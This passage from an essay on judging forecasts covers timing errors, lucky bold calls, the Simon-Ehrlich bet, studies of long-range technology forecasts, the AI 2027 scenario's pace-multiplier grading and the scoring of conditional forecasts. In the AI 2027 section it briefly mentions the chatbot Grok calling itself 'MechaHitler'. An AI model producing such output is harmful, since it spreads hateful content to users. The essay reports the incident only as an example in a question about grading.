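The opposite habit of always predicting that nothing will happen soon deserves no more credit. Someone who says "no crash this year" every year is right 85% of the time, and so is someone who always says "not within the next twelve months" about a technology.

The number of other people who made the claim also matters. If nearly everyone expected the event, being right about it hardly distinguishes one forecaster from another. And when thousands of people make different claims, a few will be right by luck. Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* illustrates this with an octopus that picked the winner of eight matches in a row at the 2010 football World Cup.

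The public tends to look for successful forecasters after a disaster, which makes the problem worse. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that if people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the forecast unless the disaster happens. Likewise, if people look up old forecasts only when a much-promoted technology has flopped, forecasters benefit from predicting that every technology will flop.

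A long series of forecasts makes it possible to test whether somebody can tell direction at all. The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published such a test in 1992. It compares a forecaster's share of correct calls with the share they could expect by chance, which is

P* = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p is the share of periods in which the market fell and q is the share in which the forecaster said it would. Suppose the market fell in 30 quarters out of 100, and three people forecast each quarter in advance.

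| | Falls called | False alarms | Correct calls | Expected by chance | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually says "fall" | 25 of 30 | 55 | 40% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Says "fall" selectively | 15 of 30 | 15 | 70% | 58% | 2.9 |
| Always says "rise" | 0 of 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% | undefined |

The test statistic is the gap between the two percentages divided by its standard error. A forecaster with no skill would score above 1.64 only about 5% of the time. Calling 25 of 30 falls is little evidence of skill, because anyone who said "fall" at random in 80 quarters would expect to call 24. Only the selective forecaster shows skill, despite missing half of the falls and being right no more often than the person who always says "rise".

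This test gives no credit for being early, so a warning issued one quarter before the market falls counts as a false alarm. Using years instead of quarters would allow for that, but it would leave 25 observations instead of 100, and few technology forecasters have made even 25 separate predictions. The original test also assumes that one period does not influence the next, which is doubtful for most technologies.

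### Whether a bold hit shows good judgment

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a bold, dated call that comes true may point to poor judgment, even though it looks like much better evidence of good judgment. All forecasters work from noisy information, and those who make extreme predictions tend to overreact to it.

Suppose inflation is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of one point, and forecasters' readings of where it is heading have normally distributed errors, also with a standard deviation of one point. On average, half of any unusual reading is noise, so a careful forecaster predicts half of what the reading shows, while a reckless one predicts all of it. When inflation turns out to be 2.5 points above average, the reckless forecaster will have predicted more than 2 points above average 69% of the time, and the careful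 one only 7% of the time. Yet over all periods, the reckless forecaster's average squared error is twice as large.

Denrell and Fang found this pattern in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the survey data as three years of quarterly forecasts for interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly called the most extreme events, six of them, had the worst accuracy overall. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few who predicted a bout of high inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250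 jeans. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

Daily Speculations, a markets blog, objects that the survey data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. The complaint is reasonable, since three years contain few extreme events and the 41.5% figure describes one person. The finding is most useful when all we know about a forecaster is one famous hit. If we have the rest of the record, we can score all of it instead.

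The argument also applies to some forecasters who were too slow. Denrell thinks the people who saw Elvis Presley and the Beatles as unlikely to succeed were probably being sensible, given what anyone could have known. Most new acts and new technologies fail, so a sceptic who gave a successful one a 5% chance may have been well calibrated across all the ones they judged.

### A bet decided by its dates

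In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made a bet about the price of metals. Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarce, while Simon believed human ingenuity would keep them plentiful. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

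Ehrlich's side had chosen the period, so they could hardly call it unfair, but it began near the end of a commodity boom. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 onwards and found that Ehrlich would have won about six times in ten. Those periods overlap so heavily that they amount to only ten or so independent decades, but that is enough to show that Simon's win owed a good deal to the starting date. Fixing the dates in advance prevents cheating, but the result can still depend on luck in when the bet starts.

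The steep rise in metal prices in the 2000s doesn't by itself show that Ehrlich was only early. Simon could reply that a building boom in China would raise prices for a while even if metal were plentiful. Both men's theories allow for some decades of rising prices and some of falling prices, so the price in any one year is weak evidence for either. To decide between them, we need evidence about what caused the rise, such as whether miners were running out of workable ore.

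### Causes without dates

The case for leniency is that people can understand why something will happen without knowing what will trigger it, or when. In 1985 two seismologists, William Bakun and Allan Lindh, forecast an earthquake of about magnitude 6 near Parkfield, California, where similar earthquakes had occurred about every 22 years since 1857. They expected it around 1988 and were 95% confident that it would come before 1993. It came in 2004, in the place they had forecast and at about the same magnitude. A 2019 opinion piece in The Washington Times makes a similar argument about public debt, saying that economists can correctly call the worldwide build-up of government debt unsustainable but cannot tell when it will lead to a crisis.

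The economist John Cochrane has defended hedgehogs along these lines, arguing that they understand how causes are linked. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, doubt that this understanding would have rescued their forecasts. They find it more plausible to defend hedgehogs on the grounds that when something really surprising happens, one of them has usually predicted it. Hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and Gardner and Tetlock regard it as a value judgment whether the hits justify them.

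Tschoegl and Armstrong go further and argue that bold forecasters are useful even when they are usually wrong. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, whose clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. His rule of thumb for them was to consult four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, and average their six forecasts. This works because hedgehogs' errors tend to cancel out. In Tetlock's data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. That is a good reason to consult several hedgehogs with opposing views, but not to trust any one of them.

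One argument against leniency is that many decisions need a date. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how one could know when "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was at about 744. It doubled by early 2000 and then crashed, but at its lowest point, in October 2002, it was still at about 777. An investor who took the speech as a warning and sold was right that a crash would come, but could not have bought back at a lower price after it.

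The date matters more when waiting is expensive. A precaution that costs $1 million a year and prevents a loss of $10 million is worthwhile only if the event comes within ten years. Seismologists filled the Parkfield area with instruments in the 1980s, and many were still running when the earthquake came in 2004 and recorded it in detail. The forecast was useful to them even though it was sixteen years early. Waiting is much more expensive for an investor who stays out of a rising stock market for six years.

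### Tests for accepting the defence

The crash table shows why forecasters who want credit for being early should have stated a time range beforehand. Without one, they can keep extending the deadline until the event is almost certain to have happened. They should also have stated a mechanism, which can be checked separately from the date. If Ehrlich's side had said which ores would run short and how miners would notice, metal prices in a single September would have mattered less.

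The error should also be small relative to the horizon. Being five years out is a minor mistake in a forecast for thirty years ahead, but a serious one in a forecast for next year. The fairest measure is the ratio of the predicted wait to the actual wait. Suppose that in 2020 one person forecast an event for 2025 and another forecast it for 2040, and it happened in 2030. The first expected to wait 5 years and the second 20, and the actual wait was 10, so both were wrong by a factor of two. As a percentage of the predicted wait, the first error would be 100% and the second only 50%. Using percentages would also favour forecasts that are too late, because their error can never exceed 100%, while the error in a forecast that is too early has no upper limit.

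If one forecaster gets leniency, rivals must get the same. In the example of the hedgehog and the fox, an allowance of 0.3 made them equal when only the hedgehog received it, but left the fox clearly ahead when both did. Someone who excuses a prediction of rapid change because it "nearly happened" should be equally ready to excuse a sceptic who said "not for decades" when the change came sooner.

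Finally, the miss should have changed the forecast. Someone who expected an event by the end of 2028 has learned something about how fast things move if it hasn't happened by then. If they only move the date to 2030, and later to 2032, they are behaving like the commentator who predicts a crash every year. In a good revision, the forecaster gives a new range and says which assumption was wrong.

A forecast that passes these tests earns credit for its direction and mechanism, but its date still counts as a miss. The Parkfield forecasters deserve credit for understanding the fault, but very little for their timing. Their record on mechanism, place and size is excellent, but they expected to wait three years for the earthquake and waited nineteen, well outside their 95% range.

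Hinton's remark about radiologists does better on some tests than on others. He named a mechanism and a time range beforehand, but he limited the claim to image analysis only after hospitals had kept hiring radiologists. If we accept that limit, we must also accept one from anyone who said in 2016 that radiologists' jobs were safe and now says they meant only employment.

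## Measuring how early or late long-range forecasts ran

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended, from business computers to human hibernation. Researchers have since graded this list and several other large collections of old forecasts. They report success rates from 14% to 89%, and much of the difference comes from how they treated forecasts that had not come true yet.

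### Grading decades-old forecasts

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts independently rated each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the five-point scale they used. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong", and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

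The scale separates early forecasts from wrong ones, but the pass mark does not. A forecast that all eight judges rated "not yet" fails, just as human hibernation did. Averaging also has odd effects. A forecast that four judges call remarkable and four say hasn't happened averages 2 and passes, while one that five call good and three say hasn't happened averages 2.4 and fails.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive by 2000. He points out that the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener treated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. On his reading, they were hugely overconfident. Someone who gives 90% to each of a hundred events when 45 happen gets a Brier score of 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would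 get by giving each event 50%.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. He suggests that computing was already becoming cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar pattern. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten US Army scientists judged the forecasts, at least four to each, and could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true" or about 0.8 for "mostly true". A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had built a complete system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally.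 The rule didn't require any army to have bought it in quantity, because that depends on politics and wars as well as on the technology. Under a rule like this, the number of radiologists that hospitals employ would not affect how Hinton's forecast was scored.

The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Kott and Perconti also report results under two more lenient standards. Of the 81 forecasts, 66 (81%) were at least half true, and at least 72 (89%) pointed to a line of research that had made progress and was still attracting investment. The second standard gives credit for direction alone. Some of the technologies in the 89% were merely late, but others may never work, since armies fund a lot of research that never produces a usable technology.

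These figures have biases in both directions. Kott and Perconti published in 2018, so a few forecasts that the judges marked false may have come true by 2020. They also turned cautious statements, such as "possible if research succeeds", into flat predictions, which held the forecasters to more than they claimed. But they left out forecasts too vague to judge, which probably raised the average.

They contrast their result with a stricter 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which examined forecasts that named a year. A forecast succeeded only if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon, early or late. If someone in 1990 forecast an event for 2010, any date from 2004 to 2016 would count. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more. Because the two studies defined success differently, the gap between 14% and 76%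 is weak evidence of which forecasters were better.

Fye's rule is also the only one of these under which a forecast can fail for being too slow. Under the others, a forecast that something will exist by 2020 counts as a hit if it arrives in 2005, so those collections can show that forecasters expected technologies too early, but hardly ever that they expected them too late. The collections also ignore technologies that nobody on the list predicted, so someone who correctly predicted three technologies and failed to predict thirty others would score 100%. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as false predictions, but did not try to measure them.

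There is a little evidence on forecasters who expected no change. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so, and experts were hardly more accurate than anyone else.

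Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to grade people who had not become famous for being right. He commissioned Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to examine predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. As he explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, the researchers searched 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction. They scored hundreds of predictions and rated the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Among the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%.

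A prediction's difficulty matters a lot in judging forecasters. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that nobody would invent time travel, while many of Asimov's were detailed and far from obvious. Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, concluded that the record was "fine". He concedes that there is no benchmark for what counts as good, and that others could read the same results differently.

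Muehlhauser was more pessimistic. When he surveyed such studies in 2019 for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he found it difficult to learn much of value from them. Many old forecasts are too vague for anyone to tell when they came true. One, from 1964, was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This was about right if wide access means thousands of users, but well over a decade too early if it means billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One, from 1980, was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

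Even a clear hit or miss may be weak evidence of how skilled a forecaster was. Old forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and nobody asked ordinary people the same questions at the time for comparison. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, because often nobody planned to check the results. If one method did better than another, there was usually no experiment to show why. Muehlhauser also doubted that the old exercises resembled the forecasts he needed to make. For the same reason, a success rate of 45% or 76% can't serve as a base rate for today's forecasts about AI.

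### Expert probabilities over 25 years

Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's projects came closest to avoiding these problems. Most of Tetlock's questions closed within five years, but he also asked a few people to forecast 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

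In 1988, 13 people judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list, and also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The researchers compared specialists, who had studied or written about the subject professionally, with well-educated generalists. Every question asked whether something would happen by a given date, so a near miss cost less than a far one. These are the average Brier scores over all three horizons:

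| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, though specialists did so less than generalists. Both groups underestimated how much borders would change, and expertise did not help there. Much the same people expected too much change on one subject and too little on the other, which is evidence against sorting forecasters into those who always expect change too early and those who always expect it too late.

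Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether people's probabilities rose sensibly with time. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. Most forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their later figures by too little, although the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. This matters when judging lateness, because someone who says 20%, 25% and 30% for these three periods implies, perhaps without meaning to, that the event will come soon or probably not at all.

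The study is small, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so the results do not show that experts can predict events 25 years ahead in a fast-moving field. Within those limits, the nuclear specialists' lead was robust. It grew slightly when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, which most of their colleagues would accept was a close call.

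The 1997 group also estimated the chance of someone using nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists gave lower figures than the generalists for the next 10 and 25 years, and scored better because none were used. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on those questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the generalists. The two groups hardly differed on the more distant future. The specialists gave a 29% chance by 2047 and 40% by 2097, and the generalists gave 30% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record would barely change anyone's estimate of the long-run risk.

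### Turning a scenario into a speed

The forecasts in all of these studies took decades to check. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI progress published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, can be checked sooner. During 2027 in the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company, speeds up research and reaches superintelligence. Because it gives many figures for 2025 and 2026, its authors can measure how fast AI is progressing compared with the scenario.

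They express this as a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. At 1, progress matches the scenario's pace, and at 0.5 it is half as fast. The group's first assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), covers the period to the end of 2025 and includes figures that illustrate the measure.

When a scenario gives a date for reaching some level, one can divide the predicted wait by the actual wait. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that level in October, after six months. That is a speed of 2/6, or 0.33. When the scenario gives a level for some date, one can divide the actual progress by the predicted progress. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario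 had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or 0.19. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. These calculations treat progress as linear. For something that grows exponentially, it makes more sense to compare logarithms.

To combine the speeds, the group sorted 15 predictions into categories, such as computing power and revenue, and averaged within each category before averaging across them. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on the kind of average, and the group summarised it as roughly 65%.

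The multiplier then rescales the rest of the story. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication and the end was 33 months after. Dividing by 0.65 turns these into 32 and 51 months, so the events of 2027 would run from December 2027 to June 2029. Other multipliers give quite different dates:

| Pace multiplier | Start of 2027 in the scenario becomes | End of 2027 in the scenario becomes |
|---|---|---|
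| 58% | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusting for that moved its range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### How much the multiplier depends on the grader

The authors graded themselves, and some of the grades required judgment. For example, they had written that by late 2025 AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In summer 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors listed this as a potential counterexample but left the question open, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted. In Tetlock's terms, they were arguing that the question was not a fair test, though they had written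 down the exception in advance.

There is no clear sign that they were lenient overall. They recorded several clear misses, and an outside assessment was more generous than theirs. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, found progress only about a month behind the scenario, with essentially everything due in August complete by the end of September. Even a one-month delay matters over a short period, because taking five months to do what should have taken four means moving at 80% of the predicted speed.

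The choice of average makes a bigger difference. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. This method gives more weight to computing power, which was mostly on pace and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions. For example, if seven computing predictions ran at 90% and eight others, two in each of four other categories, ran at 50%, the average would be 69% over predictions but 58% over categories. The AI Futures Project prefers categories because its main uncertainty is how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, but in the table the choice moves the end of the story by about a year.

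One indicator gave two different results, depending on which version of the forecast it was compared with. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest coding tasks that AI models can complete at least 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a person would take. Progress on this measure ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted in the forecast graph published in 2025. But the graph contained an error, and progress ran at 1.04 of the pace in a central trajectory from the forecasting model behind it. Credit should be based on the published graph, since people read and relied on that forecast. The corrected figure is more useful for judging the forecasting model.

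Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They put the pace of events at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on the measures and the averaging, and used about 75% as a central figure. That looks like an acceleration. If both grades had covered the same predictions, events would have advanced about 6 months through the scenario in the nine months to December 2025, and another 6.5 in the following seven and a half, a pace of about 87% for the second period.

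The 65% and 75% scores did not cover the same predictions. The forecasters had removed the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the very slow SWE-bench result, and some forecasts about computing power. Scores are comparable only on the same set of questions, as Gneiting and Raftery insist, so part of the rise may come from the change of questions. The forecasters also wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure for their worst miss, on how much the public cares about AI. Some misses don't fit on a scale of speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that the scenario had China bringing its AI companies together in a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened and could be either late or wrong.

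Rescaling also assumes that the delay will keep growing in proportion to the time elapsed. At 65%, reality was about three months behind the scenario at the end of 2025. If the cause was a one-off setback, the gap might stay at three months, and the events of 2027 would end around March 2028 instead of June 2029. The assumption is especially doubtful because progress accelerates in the scenario as AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The last stages will take even longer than the multiplier implies if that feedback is weaker than in the scenario, and reality could catch up if it is stronger.

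### The authors' own dates

In February 2026, two of the authors had median forecasts for full automation of coding that were later than the rescaled date. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. But Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to follow within about one year instead of two.

Their forecasts had moved later during 2025. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. By the start of 2026, he had moved to early 2032 for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. After that, the forecasts started to move earlier again. The table gives each author's median for the Automated Coder.

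| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the change in April. New models had kept up the fast trend in METR's measure, and the authors now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Others can check the first reason, which is a measurement, but the second is largely a matter of judgment. Still, unlike people who repeat the same warning every year, the authors moved their dates in both directions and said which assumptions had changed.

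The estimated pace changed again in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*: nineteen months after its publication, they had reached month 24 of its scenario, a pace multiplier of about 1.26.

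Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In August, the boost that AI gave to research had been one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 boost. They had twice graded the scenario as too fast, but it was now too slow on a closely related measure.

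Small measurement errors can greatly change how early or late a forecast appears. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the gain from AI in coding, meaning the speed-up minus one, was doubling every five months. A forecaster who overstates that gain by a factor of two looks badly wrong about its size but is only five months early. The same arithmetic makes the November result uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up was anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which is a gain of between 0.3 and 2. If that gain also doubles every five months, the range covers almost 14 months of progress, much more than the five-month lead.

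Lifland and colleagues took the many possible futures that their model generates, kept those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and read off the dates. In the median case, an AI able to replace the best human researchers arrived in February 2027. Unlike stretching the scenario by a constant multiplier, this method allows for acceleration. But it relies on futures that were very unlikely under the model, which suggests that something in the model was wrong, and they could not establish what. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They all now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

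Someone judging the scenario in February 2026 would have concluded that it ran too fast, and could have cited the authors' own grade and later dates as evidence. Nine months later, the same person could have concluded that it ran too slow. Both judgments concern the intermediate steps, since the scenario's main events are not due until 2027.

The dated probabilities in the August forecasts allow a fairer comparison, at least between the authors. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. Kokotajlo gave 10% by January and 50% by November, or about 30% by June, assuming his probability rises linearly. If an Automated Coder arrives by then, the likelihood ratio will favour Kokotajlo by 3 to 1; otherwise it will favour Lifland by only about 1.3 to 1 (0.9 / 0.7).

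## Forecasts that depend on a condition

The AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "barring a substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if a stated condition holds. If governments or companies cause such a slowdown and 2027 passes without that AI, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

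### Scoring "if A, then B"

Forecasting sites normally score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a pair of forecasts about whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Members put the chance at 56% if Bing had 5% of the search engine market by March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing fell short, only the 44% forecast would be scored.

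If forecasts of the form "if A, then B" are voided when A doesn't happen, forecasters still do best by reporting the conditional probability they believe, but they can avoid being scored. Someone who makes twenty confident forecasts, each depending on a condition with a one-in-ten chance, can expect only two to count. Someone who talks as if A were nearly certain is also not penalized when A fails, even though people who prepared for B have wasted their money.

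The fix is to ask for the probability of A as well. The probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so the log score for both together is the sum of the log scores for A and for B given A. Suppose Cara gives A a 90% chance, and B an 80% chance if A happens, while Dev gives 40% and 50%.

| What happens | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | ln 0.1 = −2.30 | ln 0.6 = −0.51 |
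| A, then B | ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33 | ln 0.4 + ln 0.5 = −1.61 |
| A, but not B | ln 0.9 + ln 0.2 = −1.71 | ln 0.4 + ln 0.5 = −1.61 |

If A doesn't happen, Cara scores −2.30 whatever Cara said about B. If A happens without B, Cara scores almost as well as Dev despite a much worse forecast of B, because Cara's forecast of A was better. The two parts are therefore worth reporting separately as well as in total.

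A Brier score over the same three outcomes combines the forecast for A with the forecast for B given A. If A fails, Cara's score is 0.9² + 0.72² + 0.18² = 1.36. It would have been 1.22 if Cara had given B only 50%, so the score penalizes Cara for being confident about a situation that never arose. In a related result for betting markets, Hanson (2007) proved in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the logarithmic rule is the only one under which a bet on an outcome given some condition leaves the market's probability for the condition unchanged.

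Some forecasters can reasonably decline to give a probability for the condition itself. A physicist may know how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet without knowing how much coal China will burn. The physicist can earn credit for the warming forecast alone, as long as they stated the condition beforehand, because anyone can think of a condition after a forecast fails.

### Conditional is not causal

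People often want conditional forecasts to help them choose between policies. However, the difference between the deaths forecast with a policy and the deaths forecast without it does not measure the policy's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate than without one.

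Suppose a severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe wave would kill 400,000 people and the mild one 100,000. A mandate cuts deaths by a fifth in either case, and the government imposes one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones.

| Expected deaths | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast given what the government does | 272,000 | 160,000 |
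| Forecast if someone imposed or ruled out the mandate regardless | 200,000 | 250,000 |

The figures in the first row are correct conditional forecasts and would score well. But a minister who read them as cause and effect would conclude that masks kill 112,000 people, when they save 50,000.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight makes the same objection to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use betting markets to make decisions. In such a market, people bet on how each option would turn out, and the organisers cancel the bets on options that aren't chosen. Bettors may expect Tesla's share price to be lower if the board fires Elon Musk only because they think a falling price would make the board fire him.

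Letting the market choose does not remove the problem. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher-priced contract, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but contracts on coin B are worth more, because if somebody finds out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. When someone ran this market, bettors priced B far above A until the organisers revealed which kind of coin B was.

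Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are misleading, but argues that the bias arises when people learn something after the prices are set and before they decide. Hanson suggests letting people with inside information trade, and making each decision as soon as the prices are set, with "wait" as one of the options. These remedies would help a company board that can control when it decides. They would help less with a question such as whether governments will restrict AI by 2030, because nobody controls when governments decide or what they learn beforehand.

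Karger and colleagues instead propose asking forecasters how many deaths there would be if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else equal, and comparing the answer with an ordinary forecast of deaths. Forecasters then don't have to consider what would drive a government to act. The mandate is immediate because one imposed a year from now would require them to forecast the state of the epidemic in a year as well. The ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the government will impose a mandate later, so the difference between the two answers slightly understates the mandate's effect compared with never having one.

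This repair makes the question impossible to resolve. If the government imposes no mandate, nobody sees what a mandate would have done. If it does impose one, nobody sees how many people would have died without it, and the government probably acted because the epidemic was getting worse, so everything else was not equal. Deciding at random whether to impose a mandate would solve the problem, since a coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the epidemic, but few governments would set national policy that way. Karger and colleagues instead score forecasters against one another, a method with its own difficulties.

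### Right mechanism, wrong inputs

Climate science is the best example of crediting forecasters for getting a mechanism right when their inputs were wrong. A projection of global temperature needs a model of the physics and an assumption about forcing. Forcing, measured in watts per square metre, is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Future forcing depends on population, technology and politics, which climate scientists do not claim to predict.

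Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against temperatures up to 2017. They first compared warming over time. Then they compared warming with the forcing that had actually occurred, using a quantity called the implied transient climate response:

Implied TCR = 3.7 × (warming) / (change in forcing)

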